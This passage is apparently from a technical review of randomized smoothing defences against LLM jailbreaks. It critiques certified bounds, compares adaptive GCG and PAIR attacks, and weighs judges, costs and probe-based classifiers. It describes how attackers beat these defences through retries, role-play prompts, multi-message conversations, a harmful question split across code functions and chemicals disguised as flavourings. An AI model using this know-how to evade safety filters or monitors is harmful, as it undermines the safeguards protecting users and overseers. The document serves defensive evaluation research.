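The bound requires a much higher h than necessary, although Lin and colleagues describe it as tight. By the exact binomial formula, an h of about 0.70 limits the risk to 5% with ten copies. At 0.89, the value the bound requires, the true risk is about 0.03%. For fewer than six copies, the theorem requires a refusal probability above 100%, so it gives no guarantee for the two-copy version that the paper recommends when speed matters. In tests against GCG on Llama-2, that version reduced the attack success rate from 49.4% to 1% or less.

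A more important limitation is that the theorem doesn't restrict which prompt the attacker chooses. It shows that if the model refuses most copies of a particular prompt, the vote will probably lead to a refusal, but the attacker could choose a prompt whose copies the model usually accepts. If h is 0.3 for that prompt, the attack fails about 15% of the time with ten copies and almost never with 100.

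Many attacks in the paper's tests cannot have met the condition. When the trained network chose the repairs on Vicuna, the success rate fell from 95.2% to zero for GCG and from 98% to 20% for PAIR. AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies, still succeeded on 38% of requests, compared with 80% without the defence. If all of those prompts had met the condition with δ at 5%, no more than about 5% should have succeeded.

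Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for deciding how many copies a deployed system needs once a worst-case proof has supplied h. If the bound for hidden tokens guarantees that the model will refuse at least 55% of the copies after any two edits, a vote over 1,382 copies will produce a refusal with 99.9% probability. Hoeffding's inequality deals only with chance in the sample here, because the proof about hidden tokens already accounts for the attacker's edits.

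### A Lipschitz constant in the wrong direction

Lin and colleagues go on to calculate how much noise the defence needs. They treat h as a function of q, the share of the prompt that the noise changes, and describe its sensitivity with a Lipschitz constant L. Such a constant limits how quickly a function can change. Between no noise and a noise level q, the refusal probability can rise by at most L × q, so

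h(q) ≤ h(0) + Lq.

The paper uses the opposite inequality, h(q) ≥ h(0) + Lq, and so treats the maximum rate of improvement as a guaranteed minimum. Starting from a successful attack, with h(0) = 0, it concludes that the vote is safe if

q ≥ (1/(2L)) × (1 + √((2/N) × ln(1/δ))).

An attack that noise doesn't affect shows why this fails. Its refusal probability is zero for every q, and a constant function satisfies any Lipschitz limit, including L = 10. With ten copies and a 5% risk, the formula therefore gives 8.9% as a sufficient share of the prompt to change, although the attack would still succeed every time. Once the inequality is corrected, 8.9% is the least noise that could meet the theorem's condition, and it may not be enough.

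One could instead assume a minimum rate of improvement, measured on known attacks. Like k-instability, this would be an assumption about fragility, and it could hold only over a limited range of noise because a probability can't rise above 1. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's curves also flatten as more characters change, so a rate measured at low noise would overstate the benefit of adding more noise.

According to the same part of the paper, the repair step helps because it adds changes to those made by the noise. If an attack fails after k changes and the repair makes some of them, the noise needs to make fewer. But a repair that restores the damaged words reduces the total number of changes.

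The experiments support the repair step better than this argument does. With the step added, GCG's success rate against the defence fell from 7.2% to zero for Vicuna and from 10.3% to 1% for Qwen2.5, another open model. In a small sample of prompts, though, the successful defences moved the text's representation less than the failed ones. Distance between representations isn't the same as the number of changed characters, but this result doesn't support the idea that more change means better protection.

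### What these bounds are useful for

A bound based on past attacks can help a developer choose settings. Testing every combination of noise level and number of copies against hundreds of attacks takes a lot of computation, but with a measured survival curve, the developer can calculate which combinations are worth testing. The formulas also explain why attack success in Lin and colleagues' tests depended more on the noise level than on the number of copies. The noise level determines whether most copies stop the attack, and when most do, a few copies are usually enough.

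A developer can't choose the noise level from the calculation alone, because the calculation treats more noise as always better. Robey and colleagues found that with four or fewer copies, replacing 20% of the characters sometimes gave higher attack success rates than replacing less, because their judge counted confused replies as jailbreaks. The developer also has to test whether the model can still understand harmless requests.

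These bounds can apply to long suffixes, where the worst-case bound for evenly hidden tokens guarantees nothing. They also work with models available only through an API. A developer who refits the survival curve as new attacks appear would learn whether attacks are becoming more resistant to noise, and could increase the noise before the defence fails badly.

The table compares a bound based on past attacks with a correctly computed certificate of the kind that Cheng and colleagues define.

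| | Worst-case certificate | Bound based on past attacks |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer measures | How often the model refuses noisy copies of a known harmful request | How often known attacks survive the noise |
| What the bound covers | Every prompt within r edits of that request | Attacks at least as fragile as the formula assumes |
| Length of the attack | Usually a few tokens | Can be a suffix of 100 characters or more |
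| Attacker who knows the defence | Covered within r edits | Not covered if they find an attack that survives more noise |
| Main source of error | An unlucky sample when estimating p | Future attacks that differ from the measured ones |

Both kinds of bound can apply to the same defence. With character swaps, Chen and colleagues' certificate covers any edit of about two to four characters to the requests they tested, provided the system uses their detector and its very low threshold. The (k, ε) bound estimates how well SmoothLLM's majority vote will stop GCG suffixes of about 100 characters. A developer who gives both bounds should report them separately and state which attacks the second is based on and when the measurements were made.

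## Testing the defence against attackers who know it

A worst-case certificate covers only a few edits, and a bound based on past attacks fails if an attacker finds a more robust attack. The developer has to attack the system to learn how it handles attacks outside these guarantees. Many published success rates come from a weaker test, in which researchers prepare attacks against an undefended model and replay them against the defended one.

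Replayed attacks can also become less effective for reasons unrelated to the defence. About two months after Zou and colleagues published GCG, Robey and colleagues tried to repeat its transfer from Vicuna to GPT-4. They measured a success rate of 5.6%, compared with 34.5% in the original paper. They think OpenAI had patched the model in the meantime, but a real attacker would have responded by searching for new suffixes.

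### What a fair test gives the attacker

Tests should assume that the attacker knows the type of noise, how much of the text it changes, the number of copies and the voting rule. Researchers often publish these details with their code, and anyone can run an open model. Which tokens a particular run will hide should remain unknown to the attacker, because the system picks them at random after the prompt arrives.

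Chen and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full access to the model and the defence. A black-box attacker is restricted, for example by having no access to gradients or little time. If a white-box attack succeeds on 40% of the requests, at most 60% can be safe from every attack.

The test should also give the attacker many attempts. A useful report states how many prompts the attacker could submit and how much computation went into preparing them, and counts the defence as having failed on a request if any attempt succeeded.

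Finally, tests should let the attacker make changes that the certificate doesn't cover. If a certificate covers two edited tokens, almost no attack with one or two edits should succeed, so testing those attacks can expose a mistake in the proof or the program. These tests can't show how safe the system is, because a real attacker can just as easily send a long suffix or a fluent rewrite.

Mia and colleagues point out that recent models refuse many harmful prompts even without a defence, so a low attack success rate may have little to do with the defence being tested. They recommend measuring the gain over the undefended model, and found that this gain varies considerably between models and attacks.

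### SmoothLLM and its stand-in

GCG relies on gradients, which SmoothLLM's random sampling and majority vote don't provide. Robey and colleagues conclude that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM adaptively, but their argument rules out only a direct application of GCG. Several of the image defences that failed in 2018 had also blocked gradients, and attackers bypassed them by computing gradients on an approximation of the defence.

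Robey and colleagues also tried an approximation. Their first idea was to look for a suffix that did well on average over several noisy copies of the prompt. However, changing a character can alter how the text splits into tokens, so the copies had different lengths and GCG couldn't average their gradients. They then built a stand-in for SmoothLLM that changes random tokens in the suffix, so all the copies stay the same length. They used GCG to optimise suffixes against this stand-in, then tested them on the real SmoothLLM with ten copies.

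These suffixes were no stronger than ones optimised for an undefended model. Throughout the paper, GCG ran on Vicuna and Llama-2 with full access to their weights and its usual compute budget, about 90 minutes per suffix on a fast graphics card.

The result is encouraging, but the stand-in changes tokens, whereas SmoothLLM changes individual characters. A suffix that withstands changed tokens may still fail when a character changes in the middle of a word, so GCG may have been optimizing against the wrong kind of noise. GCG's usual budget may also have been too small, because averaging over ten copies makes each trial take about ten times as much computation, and a suffix that works despite the noise is probably harder to find than one that works without it.

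Robey and colleagues also tested longer searches, using suffixes saved after every 50 rounds. The attack's success against SmoothLLM tended to rise with the number of rounds, while more copies and stronger noise reduced it. GCG had optimised these suffixes against the undefended model, so the experiment doesn't show what a longer adaptive search would find.

"SmoothLLM: Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks" argues that most of the computing burden falls on the attacker, because SmoothLLM typically needs at most 20 queries per prompt and GCG needs about 256,000 per suffix. But an attacker can reuse or share a suffix after computing it once, while the defender has to run the extra queries for every prompt, including the harmless ones.

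### A search that noise can mislead

Chen and colleagues began by fixing a flaw in earlier white-box attacks. GCG searches over tokens, but the attacked system receives text and splits it into tokens again. If the second split differs from the first, a suffix that worked during the search may fail. Their version, I²-GCG, keeps the tokens the same in both steps. This change reduced the measured robustness of most deterministic defences by more than 30%.

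The table gives the share of cases in which each defence held. ICD, Self-Reminder and PAT all add protective text to the prompt.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ICD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-Reminder | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAT | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Randomly replaced tokens | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Hidden tokens | 86% | 88% | 80% |
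| SmoothLLM's character noise | 62% | 68% | 64% |

A deterministic filter always responds the same way to the same input, so a white-box attacker can optimise against it as well as against the model. Chen and colleagues add that these defences may still be useful in practice, because real attackers usually know less about the system.

They call the figures for the randomised defences extremely loose because the noise probably kept the optimiser from finding many suffixes that would have worked.

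Noise can mislead the search because a candidate suffix's score changes every time the attacker measures it, so a poor candidate can win a round by luck. As a simplified example, suppose each candidate's score has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the best candidate's average score is better by only 0.05. To make that difference twice as large as its random error, the attacker must measure each candidate about 800 times. A round of 512 candidates then takes about 410,000 measurements instead of 512.

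An attacker with enough computing power could do the extra computation, or find a more efficient search. The noise therefore makes attacks take more computation to find, but doesn't remove them. With up to half of the tokens hidden, the certificates cover at most 14 substitutions in the padded suffix region, so they give no guarantee against an attacker who can choose all 20 suffix tokens. The true worst-case figure could be anywhere between zero and the values in the table.

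SmoothLLM's noise failed in 32% to 38% of these tests, whereas in Robey and colleagues' own experiments GCG's success rate fell below 1%. The attack in these tests was stronger, but Chen and colleagues also applied the noise to detectors, while Robey and colleagues took a majority vote over a chat model's answers. We therefore can't tell from these results how much the stronger attack contributed to the difference.

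### Adaptive tests with PAIR

In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin and colleagues run a black-box test that compares replayed PAIR prompts with PAIR aimed directly at each defended system. Each cell gives the success rate of the replayed prompts, followed by that of the direct attack.

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
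| Perplexity filter | 96% / 98% | 12% / 12% | 32% / 32% | 42% / 46% |
| Erase-and-check | 6% / 12% | 2% / 2% | 6% / 6% | 8% / 10% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% / 60% | 6% / 8% | 24% / 28% | 34% / 40% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 22% / 28% | 4% / 4% | 14% / 16% | 24% / 22% |
| DR-Smoothing, random choice | 36% / 40% | 2% / 4% | 20% / 24% | 22% / 30% |
| DR-Smoothing, learned choice | 20% / 22% | 2% / 2% | 10% / 12% | 12% / 16% |

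SmoothLLM let through 60% of the adaptive attacks on Vicuna and 40% of those on GPT-3.5-turbo. Erase-and-check stopped the most attacks, but in the same paper it roughly halved Vicuna's accuracy at following harmless instructions.

No success rate rises by more than eight percentage points, and one falls. All the PAIR figures are even numbers, which suggests that Lin and colleagues used 50 requests. SmoothLLM's increase on Vicuna would then be four requests, which could easily be due to chance. Ji and colleagues' earlier test of SemanticSmooth on Vicuna found a larger increase, from 20% to 34%.

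PAIR hardly uses knowledge of the defence. It generates persuasive prose and adjusts it based on the model's answers, just as it would against an undefended model. These small increases therefore don't show that such knowledge is of little use to an attacker. An attacker who knew how DR-Smoothing works could look for prompts that survive its repair step, or target the network that selects the type of repair.

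Lin and colleagues used only PAIR because they believe that gradient attacks require a differentiable defence. The stand-in for SmoothLLM and the tests with I²-GCG show that researchers can run gradient attacks on defences that aren't differentiable. A stronger test would include several attacks tuned to each defence, as Nasr and colleagues did in *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025.

### Repeated attempts

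A random defence can give a different result each time it receives the same prompt. Suppose the model refuses each noisy copy of a jailbreak with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and the attack succeeds if more than half of ten copies comply. The probability of six or more compliant copies is about 17%. If the attacker sends the same prompt ten times, the probability of at least one success is

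1 − (1 − 0.166)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84.

A defence that stops five in six single attempts would therefore fail most of the time against someone willing to try ten times.

This calculation applies to one prompt with a known refusal probability. A published success rate of 17% can't be used in it, because that rate is an average over many prompts. If 17% of the prompts always succeed and the rest always fail, sending each one ten times still gives a 17% success rate. To measure the effect of retries, a tester has to send every prompt repeatedly and record the results for each prompt separately.

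The defender could fix the randomness by deriving it from the prompt and a secret key, so the same prompt always produces the same copies and the same decision. Repeating the prompt is then useless, but changing an unimportant word produces a new draw. If the change doesn't affect the refusal probability, about one variant in six will still succeed. A variant that succeeds once will succeed every time, so the attacker can share it.

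Hiding the same positions in every prompt of a given length would be worse, because after enough attempts an attacker could learn which positions stay visible in most copies and put the edits there.

The defender can also use more copies, which makes the vote depend less on luck. The table gives the attacker's chance of success for two refusal probabilities.

| Copies | 60% refused, one attempt | 60% refused, ten attempts | 45% refused, one attempt |
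|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 84% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 16% | 82% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 99.9% |

The last column shows that more copies help only if the model refuses most of them. Voting over more copies also gives the attacker steadier feedback, which reduces the confusion that protected the defences in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Extra copies work best with a certificate. In the earlier example, a certificate guaranteed that the model would refuse at least 55% of copies after any two edits, and 1,382 copies kept the risk of a wrong vote to one in 1,000. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one wrong vote could still reach 63%. Doubling the copies to 2,764 lowers the risk per attempt to one in a million, and the chance of at least one wrong vote in 1,000 attempts to at most 0.1%.

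A developer can also limit the number of attempts. With ten copies and a refusal probability of 0.6, a limit of three attempts reduces the attacker's chance from 84% to 42%. Limits also slow down attacks such as PAIR that need the system's answers to improve their prompts. They do little against someone who optimises a prompt on their own copy of an open model and submits only the finished version. An attacker with many accounts can also evade them.

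### Testing the assumptions with role-play prompts

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap and colleagues wrote down the assumption behind each of six defences, predicted what the results would look like if it failed, and then ran the tests. They report fixing the predictions before looking at the data. The attacker could only send prompts and didn't know which defence was in place, so the audit isn't an adaptive test. The attacks do fall outside the certified set, because they are fluent stories, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios with no separate suffix.

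The researchers collected 100 single-message jailbreaks, mostly from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. They ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and a version of Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. The four defences most relevant to smoothing had these settings and assumptions:

- SmoothLLM voted over ten copies with 10% of their characters swapped. It assumes that the attack sits in a suffix and stops working once enough of its characters change.
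- Erase-and-check deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end. It assumes that some deletion leaves the original harmful request.
- SelfDenoise hid 30% of the tokens, had the model fill them in, and voted over seven copies. It relies on the repair to remove the attack while keeping the meaning.
- SemanticSmooth voted over seven rewritten copies. It relies on rewriting to break the attack without changing what the user is asking for.

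The first two assumptions are part of published theorems. Pratap and colleagues inferred the other two from how the methods work, because neither method has a certificate against jailbreaks.

The researchers predicted that all four would fail. Swapping some text characters leaves a story intact, and deleting its end doesn't reveal a plain harmful request. A model that fills in missing words will tend to restore the story, and a faithful paraphrase will preserve it. The table gives the attack success rates.

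| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | SelfDenoise | SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% |

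Four models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so only Phi-4 and Granite could show an improvement. No defence clearly helped both. SelfDenoise made the largest difference, cutting Granite's attack success rate from 56% to 28%, a drop too large to be chance. On Phi-4, it raised the rate from 24% to 36%, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. About 7% of the SelfDenoise runs ended in technical errors.

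Pratap and colleagues emphasise that SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38%. They suggest that character noise can stop a model with borderline safety training from refusing. This fits evidence from Shahani and Scheutz and from Vega and colleagues that noise can weaken refusals. But the p-value is about 0.03, and the audit makes 30 such comparisons, so about one would be expected to reach that level by chance even if no defence had any effect.

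Some results in the table can't be effects of the defence. Erase-and-check can block a prompt, but it doesn't change the prompts it lets through, so it shouldn't increase the success rate. Yet DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11%. If DeepSeek answered 11% of these prompts without the defence, the chance of no successes in the 100 baseline runs would be at most about one in 115,000. The baseline and defended runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their settings or in how the judge handled the answers. The same difference could explain part of Phi-4's increase under SmoothLLM.

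The more detailed results for erase-and-check support the prediction in one respect. The success rate was the same at all three depths, even when the system deleted half of the prompt, or about 198 tokens on average. In each of the 1,800 records, the shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe, so deleting more text never exposed a request that a shallower deletion had missed.

In 283 records, every version was labelled unsafe, yet the researchers count 91 of these records as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, one flagged version is enough for a refusal, so the system should have refused all 283. Either the audit's program used a different rule, or its "unsafe" label doesn't mean that the filter flagged the text. If the system had refused those prompts, the overall success rate would have been about 8% instead of 13%.

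For SemanticSmooth, the increases on Phi-4 and Granite are both small enough to be due to chance. According to the audit, seven unanimous refusals for a prompt would be enough to certify a majority at 95% confidence. The certificate would cover only the rewritings of that prompt, not edits to it.

Pratap and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter and a monitor that checks a conversation after each of four messages. The filter's perplexity score flagged none of the jailbreaks. Of 6,000 conversations that spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages, 42% ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the jailbroken conversations and 15% of the others. DeepSeek, which had refused every single-message prompt, failed in 76% of its multi-message conversations. The audit has no run of the same conversations without the monitor, so it doesn't show whether the monitor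 helped.

### False theorems and failed preconditions

A jailbreak can beat a certified defence without disproving its theorem. Kumar and colleagues' theorem for erase-and-check covers harmful requests with a short suffix, so a successful role-play prompt, which doesn't have that form, doesn't contradict it. The same applies to SmoothLLM's formula when an attack doesn't depend on a fragile suffix. As Pratap and colleagues write about their conversation monitor, the guarantee is "inapplicable rather than violated".

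The condition that Cheng and colleagues state and the inequality that Lin and colleagues use to choose the noise level are both false, because an attack can satisfy every assumption and still succeed.

A successful attack may mean that the theorem is false or that its precondition failed, and the two call for different responses. If the theorem is false, the developer needs a new proof and has to correct every radius calculated from the theorem. If the theorem is true but its precondition fails, the radii remain valid for the attacks they cover, and the developer needs another safeguard for the rest. A test can distinguish these cases only if the attack stays inside the certified set. If such an attack succeeds, the theorem or the program is wrong, or the developer's estimate of the refusal probability was wrong by chance.

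The system usually can't check the precondition, because it receives only the finished prompt. Pratap and colleagues recommend that developers write down the assumption before deployment, look for cases where the defence makes a model less safe, and test at least one attack that takes several messages.

### How the judge changes the success rate

All these results depend on a judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such judges are. They applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions, collected answers from GPT-4o mini and removed the obvious refusals. Then they labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand. An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if it showed an understanding of the harmful question and answered it completely. By this standard, 73 of the 330 answers (22%) were successes.

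The table compares some of the judges they tested. The last column, calculated from their published figures, shows the success rate a researcher would have reported using each judge on the same answers.

| Judge | Accuracy | Real successes found | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 29% | 99% | 92% |
| PastTense | 69% | 75% | 42% |
| HarmBench's prompted judge | 80% | 81% | 34% |
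| StrongREJECT | 81% | 26% | 8% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| JailMeter | 97% | 95% | 22% |

The same answers could give a success rate of 0% or 92%, depending on the judge. Accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's quality here because 78% of the answers were failures. The method based on Llama Guard was 78% accurate even though it found none of the successes.

JailMeter, Huang and colleagues' own method, extracts the parts of an answer that bear on the original question and judges only those. Its score is high partly because the same researchers chose the standard and labelled the answers. Judges designed to detect any breach of a safety policy would naturally give different verdicts from a standard that requires a complete answer. The test also left out the easy cases. Llama Guard missed all the jailbreaks in that test, but 47% of those in Chao and colleagues' set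 of 100 answers, where it wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless cases.

Even those error rates would distort a test of a defence. If half of all attacks succeeded, the success rate measured with Llama Guard would be 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.5 × 0.07, or 30%. If none succeeded, it would be 7%. A published fall from 30% to 7% could therefore mean that the defence stopped every attack, but some attacks could still be succeeding if the noise changed the kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

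Noise does seem to affect judges. For example, Robey and colleagues' keyword rule counted confused replies as jailbreaks. Their keyword list for commercial models includes "illegal" and "legally", so it would make the opposite error and count a complete set of harmful instructions with a legal warning as a refusal. They judged PAIR with Llama Guard and two other attacks with GPT-4, so their success rates for different attacks aren't directly comparable.

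A judge's errors are harder to detect when the defence and the test use the same judge, as they do in Robey and colleagues' definition of SmoothLLM. Suppose all ten copies of a prompt produce harmful answers, and the judge has an independent 47% chance of missing each one. In about 55% of runs, the judge flags at most five answers, so the vote is "no jailbreak" and SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful answers that the judge missed. The test then counts that answer as safe. It therefore reports a success rate of about 45% for the attack, although every run returns a harmful answer.

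Pratap and colleagues' audit may also have missed some jailbreaks, because it used a Llama Guard model as the judge. They gave the judge specific criteria and had three people check a sample of its decisions, which should have reduced errors. If the judge still missed many jailbreaks, the four models with a baseline of 0% may be less safe than they appear.

Some apparent jailbreaks are harmless because the attack has changed the question. Huang and colleagues found that several methods that rewrite or split up a request were much less successful than their original papers had reported, because the rewritten prompt had drifted from the harmful question and the model had answered a different one. Smaller models sometimes resisted complicated jailbreaks only because they couldn't follow the instructions. Noise could make a larger model fail in the same way, and a tester who looks only at the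 success rate could mistake that failure for a refusal.

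## Weighing the cost against other safeguards

Honest users pay for a smoothed defence with longer waits, and with answers that are worse or missing.

### Worse answers and wrongful refusals

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* measures helpfulness with 541 harmless instructions that set specific requirements, such as writing a letter entirely in lowercase. The table gives the percentage of instructions that each model followed correctly.

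| Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 36.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 19.3% | 17.2% | 34.4% | 47.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 19.8% | 17.0% | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 35.4% | 30.9% | 56.2% | 58.7% |
| DR-Smoothing, random choice | 30.5% | 28.7% | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| DR-Smoothing, learned choice | 36.7% | 33.6% | 58.0% | 61.2% |

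SmoothLLM roughly halved accuracy on the three open models. The best version of DR-Smoothing lost only 1.4 percentage points on Vicuna and 3.0 on Llama-2.

The cause of the remaining losses is unclear. DR-Smoothing is supposed to answer accepted prompts from their original text, so noise shouldn't affect those answers. If the tests followed this rule, nearly every lost point was a wrongful refusal, and the random version refused about a fifth of the instructions that Llama-2 could otherwise have followed. But in the paper's example of a harmless prompt, the model answers the repaired copy, so the figures may mix refusals with answers to slightly different instructions.

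Mia and colleagues measured wrongful refusals directly, on 250 harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark. SmoothLLM raised the refusal rate from 2.4% to 10% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 8% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B. Erase-and-check hardly changed the rate for Qwen but raised it to 46.8% for Llama, so a developer can't assume that an increase measured on one model will hold for another.

SmoothLLM also made both models answer more of the 200 plainly harmful requests in the same test, raising the share from 3.7% to 11.5% for Qwen and from 2.5% to 8% for Llama. These requests contained no jailbreak for the noise to disrupt, so the noise could only weaken the models' ordinary refusals.

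### Ten copies to answer, thousands to certify

In the tests of DR-Smoothing, a prompt took 0.7 seconds with one copy, 1.6 seconds with two and 7.7 seconds with ten. Mia and colleagues found a similar increase with SmoothLLM, which raised Qwen's average response time from 72 to 825 seconds. Llama's rose less, from 14 to 59 seconds, because choosing tools took more than half of the original time and SmoothLLM didn't slow that step down.

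The token counts in the same tests rose by only 29% for Qwen and 25% for Llama. These counts must leave out most of the copies, so a developer who budgeted from them would badly underestimate the computation needed. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

Certification requires separate computation, but the developer does it before deployment, so users never wait for it. Cheng and colleagues drew 100,000 copies for each certificate and used about 450 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours in total. If they certified 100 requests at nine noise levels, each certificate took about half a GPU-hour. The developer has to repeat the work whenever the model or the noise changes.

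A live system also needs more than ten copies to benefit from a certificate, because a vote over a small number of copies can go wrong by chance. For the earlier 40-token request with ten tokens shown, the guaranteed share of refusals after two edits was 54.8%. At that share, a vote over ten copies could let the prompt through about 27% of the time, and refusing it with 99.9% probability requires about 1,500 copies. After one edit, the guaranteed share was 74%, and 60 copies are enough for the same probability.

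### When a detector in front costs less

SmoothLLM generates a full answer to every copy of the prompt, while a smoothed detector generates only a one-word verdict on each. With the detector, the chat model then answers each accepted prompt once, using the original text.

The table compares the computation for a 100-token prompt and a 300-token answer. It counts each token the chat model reads or writes as one unit and leaves out the judge that SmoothLLM needs.

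| Arrangement | Units |
|---|---|
| No defence | 400 |
| Ten full answers | 4,000 |
| Ten verdicts, then one answer | 1,410 |
| 60 verdicts, then one answer | 6,460 |
| 60 verdicts from a detector a tenth of the size, then one answer | 1,006 |
| 1,500 verdicts from the same small detector, then one answer | 15,550 |

With ten copies and models of equal size, the detector needs less computation unless the prompt is more than about nine times as long as the answer. It could need more when someone pastes in a long report and asks for a one-line summary, because both arrangements read the report ten times and the detector saves very little writing. Using a small detector changes the comparison most, if it can still recognise harmful requests with most of their words hidden. Even with a small detector, the 1,500 copies for a two-edit guarantee take almost 40 times as much computation as an undefended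 answer.

### Detection from a single copy

Safeguards without a certificate are usually much faster. *SoK* (2025) compared jailbreak guardrails and found that most added no more than about half a second of delay. SmoothLLM let through 30.3% of attacks, the highest share in its group, and had a comparatively high false-alarm rate.

Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, look for signs of an attack in the model's predictions. Given a harmless prompt, a model usually has one or two likely candidates for the first token of its answer. A jailbreak tends to spread the probability over more candidates. Their method, SPD, takes the 50 highest probabilities at each of the first five positions and passes these 250 numbers to a small classifier trained on successful attacks and harmless prompts.

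On Llama-2, SPD took 0.23 seconds per prompt, compared with about 19.5 seconds for SmoothLLM with ten copies. SPD caught 99.75% of GCG prompts and all the AutoDAN prompts. On Vicuna, it caught 79% of PAIR prompts, while SmoothLLM with character swaps caught 17%.

The next table gives the share of harmless prompts that each method wrongly flagged. In each cell, the first figure is for everyday instructions and the second is for questions about whether a sentence contains an answer.

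| Model | SPD | SmoothLLM with swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.25% / 0% | 57.75% / 90.7% |
| Vicuna | 12.5% / 11.65% | 12.5% / 46.05% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13% / 7.6% | 6.75% / 28.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10% / 9% | 2% / 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.5% / 10.8% | 0.75% / 0.6% |

SmoothLLM's very high figures for Llama-2 may come partly from keyword scoring, which would also count a confused apology as a refusal. On the GPT models, SPD had access to only the five highest probabilities at each position, and it flagged about one in ten harmless prompts. SmoothLLM flagged very few harmless prompts on GPT-4o mini, but it caught only 11% of the GCG attacks there, compared with 96% for SPD.

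SPD needs access to token probabilities and examples of successful attacks. The main tests used the same types of attack it had trained on, prepared against undefended models. An attacker with the model's weights could look for a prompt that jailbreaks the model and produces normal-looking probabilities. SPD always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so it lacks the randomness that hampered the optimiser in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

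### Classifiers on real traffic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains separate classifiers to block answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training examples are synthetic and follow a written "constitution" of rules. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

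That version checked the prompt and the answer separately, and attackers exploited this. Some scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so the answer looked harmless on its own. A smoothed detector that reads only the prompt would have trouble with both attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer together with the prompt while the model is writing. A linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the model's internal activations, scores every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This takes 3.5% of the computation the earlier design needed. If the earlier design's overhead were still 23.7%, the new overhead would be less than 1%, whereas generating ten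 full answers instead of one adds about 900%.

Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without affecting them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the share of wrongful refusals could be lower. But the improvement over the first version is smaller than it seems, because a classifier of the older design flagged only 0.073% in the new paper's comparison.

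These rates are low partly because ordinary users rarely ask about these weapons. The researchers note that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) uses 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones. Users failed to get an answer 26% of the time with a guard model or a probe, compared with 8% without either. A biologist could therefore fail to get an answer much more often than the average user.

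The evidence that Anthropic's system is secure comes from testers who tried to break it. Over roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of an improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

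Google's researchers also use probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes outperformed classifiers built from language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further, although the error bars were wide.

Running a smoothed detector only on prompts flagged by a lightweight probe would save computation in the same way, but it would break the certificate, because an attack that evades the probe never reaches the detector. Running both on every prompt and refusing if either flags it preserves the certificate, since an extra safeguard can't turn a refusal into an acceptance. However, the combined system also refuses every harmless prompt that either safeguard would wrongly refuse on its own.

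### Newer models, long prompts and agents

Most of the smoothing studies used open models with seven or eight billion parameters, such as Vicuna, Llama-2 and Llama-3, or older commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The audit by Pratap and colleagues and the tests by Mia and colleagues include models from 2026, but neither used the heavy masking that a worst-case proof for a majority vote requires.

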